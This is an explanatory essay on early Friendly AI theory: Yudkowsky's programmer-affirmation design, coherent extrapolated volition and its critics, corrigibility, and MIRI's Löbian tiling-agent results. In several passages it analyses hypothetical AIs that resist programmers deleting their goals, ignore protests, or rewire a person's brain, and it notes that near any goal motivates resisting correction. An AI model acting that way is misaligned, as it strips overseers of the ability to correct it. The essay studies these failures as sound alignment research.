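The AI has a single top-level goal, or supergoal, which is Friendliness. It pursues every other goal as a subgoal, only because it predicts that this will lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky calls such a system "cleanly causal". Each subgoal is a belief about what leads to what, so the AI drops the subgoal when it drops the belief.

One example in *Creating Friendly AI* is an AI sold for data mining that is 98% confident that fulfilling a user's request leads to Friendliness. The other 2% leaves room for it to learn exceptions, such as requests from Saddam Hussein. The AI does not have to weigh obedience against Friendliness in such cases, because it obeys users only as a means to Friendliness.

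Even if programmers want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself, Yudkowsky says they should not make self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value than the first. They want the AI to improve itself because a more capable Friendly AI could do people more good, and the AI should want it for the same reason. If self-improvement were a separate goal, the AI would still pursue it after discovering that it no longer helped anyone.

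This structure makes the drives that Omohundro later described depend on the supergoal but does not remove them, since a chess robot's pursuit of more computers is also a subgoal. The safety of the whole system therefore depends on the AI's concept of Friendliness.

### How a programmer's word becomes evidence

A young AI may be unable to see why curiosity, for example, is worth having. Its programmers can tell it that curiosity is worth having, which Yudkowsky calls a programmer affirmation. The AI treats the typed words as sensory data, rather than as a command or an established fact, and estimates how likely they would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

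In his example, the AI gives a probability of only 10% to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It also has expectations about what the programmer will type, which he sets out as 100,000 equally likely possible worlds:

| | Programmer affirms the claim | Programmer denies it | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 9,000 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Claim is false | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 | 90,000 |

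When the AI reads "curiosity leads to discoveries", it can narrow the possibilities to the 9,009 worlds in the first column. The claim is true in 9,000 of them, so its probability rises from 10% to 99.90%. If the programmer types nothing, the AI's confidence that the claim is false rises from 90% to 95.24%, because it expects programmers to mention useful habits. Yudkowsky notes that nobody intended this effect.

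The jump to 99.90% depends almost entirely on the 9 worlds in which the programmer affirms a falsehood. They are 1 in 10,000 of the worlds where the claim is false. If $f$ stands for that fraction, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{affirmed})=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+f\times 0.9}=\frac{1}{1+10f}$$

If the AI thinks that programmers affirm 1 of every 100 false claims, the probability it assigns to an affirmed claim drops to about 91%. At 1 in 10, the probability is 50%, so the AI considers the claim equally likely to be true or false. Forgetfulness matters far less, since even if the programmer mentioned true claims only half as often, an affirmation would still raise the probability to 99.80%.

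Yudkowsky says he made up the numbers and chose only their proportions with care. But one false affirmation in 10,000 would be an extraordinary record for anyone giving opinions about how minds work, and the design includes no way to find the true rate before the AI starts to rely on it.

The same arithmetic explains why he forbids programmers to exaggerate. If a fifth of the statements they label 99% certain turn out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Over time it should also test what they have told it. Once its own experience supports the value of curiosity strongly enough, for example, the programmers' original affirmation of that value no longer matters.

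### Who vouches for the programmers?

The AI's belief that false affirmations are rare also comes from the programmers. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular but does not think it fatal, because the AI can check how accurate the programmers are. If they give 100 statements a probability of 95% each, about 95 of them should turn out true. This check works well for claims about curiosity but less well for claims about Friendliness, where the AI has little to compare the programmers' word against.

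The programmers' reassurance also has a limit. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are deluded and have vastly overstated all their affirmations. If they assure it that they are reliable, the probability stays at 0.2% under Bayes' theorem, because deluded programmers would be equally likely to say so. Their affirmations cannot raise the AI's confidence above 99.8% unless it finds some other reason to trust them. Writing the trust into the source code would only delay the problem, because the AI would eventually realise that the programmers wrote the code.

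A doubt of 0.2% does little harm. Yudkowsky worries more about what happens if the AI catches its programmers lying. An honest mistake on one question is weak evidence that they are unreliable on another, and the AI can use the reasoning methods they taught it to look for more mistakes. But programmers who lied may also have tampered with those methods to hide the lie. If the lie concerns something basic to the goal system, the AI may have to discard nearly everything it learned from them, including the belief that they know what Friendliness is. Yudkowsky calls this a "crisis of Bayesian affirmation". What the AI does next depends on whether it has learned anything about Friendliness without relying on what its programmers told it.

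### A goal the AI can be wrong about

Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop people from changing them. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with three supergoals that resists its programmers' attempt to delete the third, because its future self would then pursue only the other two.

Yudkowsky's remedy is "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, just as its description of the sky is a hypothesis about the sky. He compares this with two simpler goals. If the AI aims to satisfy whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness", it can replace the stored content with something easier to satisfy. If it aims to satisfy one fixed description, it will not make that substitution, but it will defend the description even when the description is wrong. An AI that aims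 at what its description is meant to capture has no reason to do either.

Such an AI discounts its plans for the chance that it has misunderstood the goal. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the AI gives the plan an 81% chance of being Friendly. (This ignores the chance that the description is wrong but the plan is Friendly by luck.) The discount usually applies equally to every option and so doesn't affect the choice, but it does when one option would cut the AI off from further information. Suppose Friendliness might mean X or Y, and the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it does not. It then has a reason to ask them and to leave them able to answer. Dewey's 2011 formula expresses a similar uncertainty about the goal, and later work on assistance games formalized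 the idea.

Four short dialogues in the book show what can still go wrong. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

- The first AI has a fixed goal and ignores his protests.
- The second has the goal of satisfying him, so it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.
- The third accepts that he knows better and revises its goal, but it has already converted the Midwest.
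- The fourth has learned that a short delay costs much less than a mistake of that size, and it asks him first.

Yudkowsky did not think external reference was enough by itself, because calling a number a probability does not make it one. If the "probability" of a goal goes up whenever someone types a certain sentence, the AI's real goal will be to get that sentence typed. This is the same problem as AIXI's reward button.

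He also saw that the programmers' influence would weaken as the AI grew more capable. A superintelligence that could already predict everything they might say would learn almost nothing from hearing it, so their protests would no longer change its mind, even if its whole way of representing goals was wrong.

### Correcting the makers' mistakes

Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics" to deal with errors in the design itself. The AI regards its entire goal system as the product of a chain of causes. The programmers had intentions, turned them into a design, and wrote the code, and something may have gone wrong at any step.

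He compares this to typing. An AI that is typing "friendly" and sees "frq" on the screen will delete the stray letter, unless it has some reason to think the letter is an improvement. It should treat a bit flipped by radiation, a bug in its code or a bad decision about its architecture the same way, by trying to restore what the programmers would have produced without the error.

The training would begin with typing errors. A programmer would type "You have been Fierndly" and then correct it, teaching the AI that keystrokes can differ from intentions. The AI would next learn from decisions that the programmers based on beliefs later disproved by evidence. Eventually it should be able to find mistakes in the programmers' moral reasoning, and even to give up causal validity semantics if they came to regret it.

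To spot a moral mistake, the AI needs a standard for what its programmers ought to have wanted, which is harder to find than the correct spelling of a misprinted word. Yudkowsky started from the rule that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes, but tracing the causes back leads to a time before life, when there was nothing valid to start from. He therefore proposed that the AI judge each of its principles by all the others together, as he thought human philosophers do. He called this conclusion "very tentative" and expected it to need correction.

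Yudkowsky also did not want the AI to inherit the quirks of one programmer. Its principles should rest on what almost all humans have in common, which he pictured as laying everyone's preferences on top of one another. He expected selfish preferences to largely cancel out, because each favours a different person, and altruistic ones to reinforce each other. The book gives no procedure for measuring or adding up these preferences, so the claim that altruism would win is a conjecture. By 2004 he had replaced this account of Friendliness with coherent extrapolated volition.

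### The exchange with Hibbard

In May 2003, on two mailing lists, Bill Hibbard criticized the book and the Singularity Institute's shorter guidelines. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the guidelines told the AI to judge what was "valid", "good" or "mistaken" but didn't define these words. He argued that the definition of Friendliness didn't help, because only a superintelligence could know most of humanity well enough to apply it. Until the AI became one, it would have to learn from values that its programmers chose.

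He thought this gap would suit the wealthy organisations that could afford the largest computers. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political or military power. He thought only a public movement and an agency with enforcement powers could make them choose other goals.

Yudkowsky (2003) conceded the point about definitions the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, writing that "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations the AI knows how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI, and he had done neither.

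He did not concede the point about politics. He argued that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger is that someone will do it by accident. In his view, anyone who knew how to give an AI any values could give it values that represent humanity fairly, so there would be nothing to fight over. He also could not believe that a person capable of learning to do this would use it for something "small and mean".

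Accidents are a real danger, but this is a weak answer to Hibbard. An organisation can know how to build a fair AI without wanting to, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence that technical understanding improves people's motives. Hibbard's forecast that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs has held up. So has Yudkowsky's warning in the same message that enough computing power might let people build AI without understanding it.

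### Bayesian reasoning or reinforcement?

Hibbard also argued that Bayesian reasoning is not a sufficient model of intelligence, and that reasoning has to develop from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and punishment. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning depends on reasoning instead, and pointed to a passage in *Creating Friendly AI*.

In that passage, an AI whose goal is to cause a loud noise watches a thunderstorm and notices that flashes of light come before loud noises. It becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noises, and estimates that if they do, a flash will produce a noise 95% of the time. The AI can flash its monitor, which has a value of −1 to it, while a noise has a value of 100. The expected value of the noise from a flash is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, which outweighs the −1, so the AI tries it.

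Nothing happens. Silence had a 5% probability if the hypothesis was right and was certain if it was wrong, so the AI's confidence in the hypothesis falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20), or about 17%. The expected payoff is now about 16, which still justifies a second attempt. After another silence, its confidence is about 1% and the expected payoff is 0.94, less than the cost of trying again, so the AI stops, having learned from failure without any signal for pain or frustration.

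Hibbard (2003), in his own *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that the passage describes one Bayesian way of learning from reward but does not prove that all such learning originates in Bayesian reasoning. He added that learning came first in the evolution of brains. He was right that the example does not prove the general claim. It does show that a designer could get the benefits of reinforcement from explicit beliefs, as Yudkowsky's design required, provided that someone supplies the hypotheses and starting probabilities.

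Hibbard instead proposed requiring only that the AI's reasoning be accurate, and putting safety into its initial values, which should be simple measures of human happiness. A baby first loves its mother for touch, warmth and milk, and those simple values grow into a rich attachment as it learns about the world. Hibbard expected an AI's values to develop the same way, and to keep changing as human values changed.

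This would be much easier to start building than causal validity semantics, but an AI can easily satisfy a simple measure in the wrong way. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The same year, Hibbard proposed a two-layer system in which people's expressions of agreement train the AI to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognises then trains its actions. This measure is less crude, but the AI could still change what people agree with, a danger Hibbard later tried to remove.

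The philosopher Colin Allen made a related complaint in 2012, in a published response to a later essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had claimed that programmers who want an AI to discover the orbits of the planets need to know only the mathematics of Bayesian probability. Allen called this facile and asked whether Bayesian theory could also discover how to make an AI "nice", and if not, why not. *Creating Friendly AI* contains a partial answer, since it treats the programmers' statements as the evidence about Friendliness. But an astronomer can test a theory of orbits by checking where a planet appears, and the book does not say what observation would show an AI that both it and its programmers had misunderstood Friendliness.

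### What nobody could build, and what Yudkowsky said later

A programmer in 2001 could have written the update rule for affirmations in an afternoon, but the rest of the design was missing. The AI had to understand typed sentences and form concepts such as "curiosity" and "programmer", and for this Yudkowsky relied on a separate theory of intelligence that he was still developing. He gave no method for setting the AI's starting probabilities, no algorithm for telling a programmer's error from a programmer's intention, and no test for whether the AI had settled on the right principles. He thought external reference semantics would be fairly simple to add to existing systems with explicit goals, but not enough for a superintelligence.

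Yudkowsky's own opinion of the work soon fell. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2001 he had treated Friendly AI as a precaution, something to do "just to be sure", because he had not been certain that a superintelligence could devote itself to a worthless goal such as making paperclips. He changed his mind after coming to see intelligence as a physical process that steers the future towards outcomes that its utility function ranks highly. He then concluded that a design he had made in 1997, before *Creating Friendly AI*, would certainly have wiped out humanity.

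In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this change to late 2002, some months before the exchange with Hibbard. He writes that he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 but had kept planning to build an AGI. He then decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. His homepage later advised readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

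Shane Legg objected to the new plan in the comments below that essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner if the result is not Friendly. This is a fair answer to the worry about speed, but not to the worry about working without a concrete design. *Creating Friendly AI* illustrates that second worry, because Yudkowsky could work out exactly how an AI should update on the sentence "curiosity leads to discoveries" but had no AI that could understand it.

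## Coherent extrapolated volition: can the goal itself be specified?

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a machine that keeps improving its idea of Friendliness, but does not define what that idea should approach. In 2004 Yudkowsky offered a definition, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wish they were, wherever those wants agree.

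Yudkowsky's simplest example concerns a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. The extrapolation here is so short that nobody notices it. It is much longer if Fred has never heard of a computer and we have to work out what he would want from a superintelligence.

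### Why not write the values down?

If human motivation has 245 components and programmers copy only ten of them into an AI, the AI will disregard the other 235. For example, an AI that cares only about protecting people from harm will take away their liberty. The figure of 245 is illustrative, but Yudkowsky thought that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that people overlook most of them because everyone they argue with has the same ones.

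This idea is known as the complexity of value. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. The list begins with life, consciousness, health, pleasure and happiness and continues for another 25 items, but is surely incomplete.

Even a complete list of values would permanently fix the opinions of the people who wrote it. Ancient Greek programmers might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and today's programmers have no guarantee that their own values will look better in a thousand years. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to specify a procedure for finding the values instead of listing them.

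### What the program would have to do

The AI would begin by modelling each person's mind well enough to predict their choices. In a comment on a 2012 essay about CEV, Yudkowsky called this straightforward in principle, as perfect chess is, because Solomonoff's theory already defines the ideal predictor. But an accurate model will predict that someone who mistakes bleach for water will drink it. To help her, the AI has to separate what she wants from what she believes and replace the false belief. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, which would make this separation difficult.

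A sufficiently detailed model of a person might also be conscious. Yudkowsky hoped that coarser models would be enough, since a program might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to something without being able to predict any one person's answer. He worried that using only coarser models could bias the results, especially about which simulations are conscious.

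The program then extrapolates each modelled person's volition by giving them true beliefs, more time to think, more of the character they wish they had, and years of growing up together with the others. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the plan from Fred's volition. Each change to a modelled person has to be an operation that a computer can carry out on a model of a mind. The 2004 paper defines none of these operations and calls the whole procedure "something complicated".

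The program then looks for agreement. It discounts wishes that are hard to predict (Yudkowsky calls this "spread") or that contradict themselves ("muddle"). He expected many disagreements to disappear at this stage because they rest on factual mistakes. In those that remain, a strong, clear preference in 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%, so the process is not a simple majority vote. If the program multiplies the number of people by the strength of their wish, the 10% win once their wish counts as more than six times as strong. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot establish that one person's wish is six times as strong as another's. Yudkowsky did not supply another measure.

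Finally, the AI acts, and it needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

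Yudkowsky revised part of this before finishing the paper. He decided that the rules about influence belonged to a society living under CEV, and that the starting program's main job was to work out what program humanity would want in its place. Requiring too much compromise would make the programmers' first attempt hard to replace.

### When the order of the facts matters

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a hypothetical novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's extrapolation include reading it?

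The case becomes harder if the order of learning matters. Suppose Anna, an altruist, will read the novel and will also learn, in vivid detail, what her donations do for the people who receive them. If she reads the novel first, she becomes an egoist, and the details do not move her. If she learns about the donations first, she commits herself to giving, and the novel then seems to her like a clever excuse. Anna ends up knowing the same facts in either case, but each version of her thinks the other went wrong.

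"Knew more" describes the egoist and the altruist equally well, and further thought only makes each more settled. The definition also requires the program to extrapolate people as they would wish, so it could use the order Anna prefers. But the egoist would choose one order and the altruist the other. Yudkowsky recognized that such questions are circular and proposed starting with the present self, who can say what she would count as becoming wiser. Present Anna would probably leave out the novel. But the same rule could let a slave owner leave out the books that would have made him an abolitionist. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's aim of using CEV to discover which of today's normal practices are crimes.

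The program could instead act only where both Annas agree. That works for many questions, since neither wants to drink bleach. But when they disagree about whether the AI should help distant strangers, doing nothing gives the egoist what she wants. Yudkowsky would let the program try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent answer, but here each order of learning produces a coherent answer, and the answers differ.

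He was not very worried about the general problem. He replied that if different starting points lead to different self-consistent results, any of them will do as long as it is a good place to live. This is reasonable when all the results are decent, but which version of Anna the program picks matters a lot to the strangers.

Carlsmith traces the problem to the fact that a person's real values are not written down anywhere in the brain. If they were, the program could add knowledge and check that the values stayed the same. Because they are not, the values are whatever the procedure produces, so they cannot be used to test whether the procedure was right.

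### A parliament of possible selves

Philosophers had already examined the idea that what is good for a person is what an ideally informed version of that person would recommend. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2012), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, applied four objections by the philosopher David Sobel to the extrapolation of a single person:

- A person's ideal self would give different advice at different times, and it is unclear which advice counts.
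- Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one may bias a person's judgement of the next. The ideal self might need amnesia between lives, and when all the memories returned at once, it might no longer judge the earlier lives as it had while living them.
- This process might drive the ideal self mad.
- The ideal self might look on the real person as people look on severe brain damage, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead.

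Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that CEV only has to guide an AI well enough to produce a good outcome, not define what is good in every case. They suggest simulating many versions of a person and having them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. This avoids the first three objections, although no member will have lived every life. The fourth objection still stands, and someone has to choose which versions to include.

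The rules of such a parliament matter too. In one version of Bostrom's model, power goes to a random member if the negotiations fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that in a parliament of all humanity, this rule could let a small, cruel minority extort everyone else. Suppose 1% of the members sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad for the others as heaven is good. If the talks fail, an ordinary member's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in the universe in return for a deal that avoids the random draw. Yudkowsky accepted this point in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. He wrote that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

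He also considered that 90% of extrapolated humanity might vote for a right to own artificial people as slaves. His remedy is to extrapolate the project's contributors separately and give them a yes-or-no vote on the result. This would stop the slavery, but it gives the builders a power that CEV was meant to spread across humanity.

Another remedy is to set a few rules that no extrapolation can override. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a "floor" of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, on the grounds that almost any goal depends on them. A CEV agent would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of a well-meant lie, and the floor would forbid this. In 2004, Yudkowsky rejected a built-in bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. A floor with only four items reduces that risk, but people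 would still have to specify them.

### Hibbard's critique and Goertzel's alternative

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed that the theory no longer used undefined words such as "good" but predicted that the extrapolation would not converge. Any forecast of humanity's development is a probability distribution over many futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them.

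Yudkowsky has answered that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of human wishes that agree, not that they necessarily will. People might never agree about pizza toppings but still agree that they do not want to become paperclips. If they agree on nothing, the AI shuts down. Hibbard's best point is that a shutdown does nothing to stop other people from building a dangerous AI by other means. He also expected the US government to take over any small group that got close to success. He recalled that in 1977 it had threatened a computer scientist, George Davida, over a patent application for an encryption device.

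His other objections vary in strength. He argued that CEV supplies no values for the period in which the AI is still learning, and that learning without rewards might be too inefficient to work. Language models have since learned a great deal by predicting text, which weakens the claim about efficiency, but it is still unclear what an AI would be trying to do while it learns. He thought the warning about smiley faces assumed a superintelligence unable to tell people from drawings. However, an AI could know the difference and still have a goal that drawings satisfy. He also cited Gödel's theorem, that any consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some truths unprovable, as an obstacle to proving that an AI's goal will never change. The theorem does not show that this particular statement is unprovable.

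Hibbard preferred that the AI keep interacting with people rather than compute a "final" volition in advance. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also disliked the idea of deciding people's growth for them. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. An AI looks inside Fred's mind, finds that Susie reminds him of his mother, and concludes that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by the match. Few people would be grateful if the AI acted on this. Goertzel argued that discovering such things for oneself is part of being human.

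In Goertzel's alternative, a program searches for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and as similar as possible on average to the sets people have now. Goertzel thought that programmers could already build a prototype with simple software agents. In his experiments with a reasoning program, repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes led very far from the original beliefs, even when there was a consistent set close to them. CEV might likewise end up far from people's current goals and beliefs, whereas his method searches directly for a consistent set near them.

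But "similar on average" can be measured in more than one way. Suppose three people want to spend 0%, 0% and 90% of a budget on parks. A figure of 0% minimizes the average distance from their wishes, while 30% minimizes the average squared distance. Goertzel acknowledged that his method had many such free parameters. He called them a feature and suspected that CEV would have just as many if anyone wrote it out precisely. He also accepted that his method would inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. In 2012 he renamed it coherent blended volition because readers had confused aggregation with averaging, according to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*. By then he doubted that any method could guarantee friendliness (Goertzel and Pitt 2012, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*).

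### Agreeing on the question

Yudkowsky thought that people who disagree about values could still agree to use CEV. He imagined cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking themselves what advice they would give an atheist who was building a superintelligence. They could not expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him to extrapolate everyone's volition, and they should then follow the same advice themselves.

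*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) interprets the story as one in which the two sides discover that they share a single volition, and rejects that framing. Yudkowsky claimed only that each side could accept the procedure while expecting a different answer. The Arbital page compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experiment. This comparison assumes that questions about values, like the question of the electron's mass, have an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and Anna's case suggests that they may not. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) argues that CEV treats idealised wishes as truer than the ones people actually express. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also declines to assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

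### Karnofsky's first objection

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. The discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces his first objection, which applies to any AGI that maximises a supposedly friendly utility function.

Karnofsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that the Institute has built a vastly superhuman AGI and has a formal argument that its utility function is friendly. He also supposes that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. He still put the chance that switching the AGI on would lead to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would produce at more than 90%.

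Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice still prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky thought this comparison understated the danger. The formula might capture the programmers' values exactly, but those values might be catastrophic in an unforeseen way. Or the utility function might be fine while the AGI's prior or world model contained a flaw that emerged only after the AGI had changed its surroundings. By the Institute's own reasoning, even a small error in any of these would probably be fatal. He also objected that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

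Even a careful team could easily fail if many parts of a design all have to be right. If there are 45 such parts, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole design has about a 10% chance. But this calculation assumes that no error can be corrected later. If the AI can find and repair its makers' mistakes, as Yudkowsky intended, only the parts that do the repairing have to be right at the start. If there are five of those, the chance that all of them are right is about 77%. The objection is therefore strongest against a fixed utility function. It still applies to CEV, because a flaw in the extrapolation would also distort the AI's judgment of what needs repair.

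Yudkowsky considered one outside check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He recognized that a judge shocked by the future could not easily tell a programming error from moral progress. An American of 1800, for example, would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

The first reply in the thread was that not trying to build a friendly AGI is worse, because an AGI built without this effort would almost certainly be unfriendly. Even if so, that does not make the plan safe, and Karnofsky thought there was a third option, an AI that serves as a tool and does not act on its own. Other readers worried that an AI with almost the right values might keep people alive in a world worse than extinction, whereas an AI indifferent to people might just kill them.

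### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky has since rejected CEV as a goal for a first AGI. According to the Arbital page, terms such as "know more" are so complicated that the AI would first have to learn to do what its makers mean. CEV would be built on that ability, which would in turn be built on a system for learning goals. Getting all of this right the first time seems improbable, so the page recommends starting with an AGI that performs a limited task and leaving CEV for a second AGI.

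In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still give CEV as their answer to the title question. They would extrapolate the volition of all living people, which they consider the obvious default on which many parties could agree. A commenter on the Arbital page had objected that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and so was an odd way to avoid conflict with them. Yudkowsky and Soares now consider the topic mostly a distraction, because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal.

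In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that CEV is too complicated to teach an AI on the first try, as well as too complicated to write by hand. He reasons that a false belief makes an AI's predictions fail, so training can correct it, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong utility function in the same way, and many different utility functions are stable under reflection. The alternative he describes is a "corrigible" AGI, which does not want exactly what people want but still lets them correct it. He considers this less hopeless than CEV but still unworkable as things stand, because an AGI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist correction.

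## MIRI's attempt to find the mathematics of a trustworthy agent

A perfect definition of the right goal would be of little use without a machine that reliably pursues it. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) later published, Yudkowsky guessed that specifying the goal would take 10% of the work on Friendly AI, and that the other 90% would go into the rest of the AI, so that the goal still worked after the machine improved itself. MIRI had shifted its effort to technical research of this kind at the start of 2013.

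MIRI's researchers already had an ideal agent on paper, AIXI, but it has unlimited computing power, is not part of the world it acts on, and never has to judge a rewritten version of itself. MIRI wanted a theory of agents without these advantages, since no agent that people could build would have them.

Soares and Fallenstein explained the plan by comparing it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. MIRI hoped to provide a similar ideal for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that engineers in many fields had built things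 first and found the theory later, but they thought this unacceptable where a mistake could put lives at risk.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its successor

An AI that improves itself has to judge successors more capable than it is. It cannot predict everything a successor will do, because a successor it could predict that well would be no smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The original AI therefore has to rely on a general argument, such as "my successor acts only when it has proved an action safe, so whatever it does will be safe".

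Their 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced as a draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, examines this argument in formal logic. It studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if $T$ contains a proof that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must also prove that if $T$ contains a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

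This looks trivial, but Löb's theorem of 1955 rules it out. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ contains a proof of $P$". The theorem is:

$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can also prove $P$ itself. If $T$ could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including that burning down the laboratory is safe.

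Suppose $T$ proves that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. Logicians can construct a sentence $L$ that means "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". If $L$ is provable, then $T$ can also prove that $L$ is provable, and combining this with $L$ gives a proof of $P$. By the starting assumption, $P$ is therefore true. So if $L$ is provable, then $P$. But that is $L$ itself, so $L$ is provable, and $P$ follows.

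The parent can therefore approve its successor only by proving in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, which the Vingean principle rules out. Requiring a safety proof for every change to the code does not help, because that requirement creates the difficulty.

One way around this problem is to give each successor a weaker logic, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. If the first agent's system is three levels above ordinary arithmetic, its child's can be two levels above and its grandchild's one. The great-grandchild has only ordinary arithmetic and cannot approve a child that uses the same system. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, even though the aim is self-improvement.

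Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial remedies. The first is an endless series of systems, $T_0, T_1, T_2$ and so on, in which each accepts the proofs of the next. If the acceptance were unconditional, $T_0$ could move all its own proofs up a level and use this to prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. So $T_n$ accepts the proofs of $T_{n+1}$ only if the number $n$ does not encode a contradiction in standard set theory. $T_0$ can check this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, which blocks the argument. The series can continue forever, but $T_0$ "proves" that set theory contains a contradiction somewhere, which is an undesirable belief for a powerful AI.

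The second remedy adds an unknown number $k$ to the logic. As long as $k$ is above zero, the agent may accept what its successor proves, with $k$ lowered by one. The agent can never prove how large $k$ is, but people outside the system can see that $k$ may be as large as they like, so the trust lasts for any finite number of generations. It is hard to say, though, what $k$ would mean to an agent that reasoned this way. The two constructions show that trust between equals is possible despite Löb's theorem, but neither is a candidate for a real machine's beliefs.

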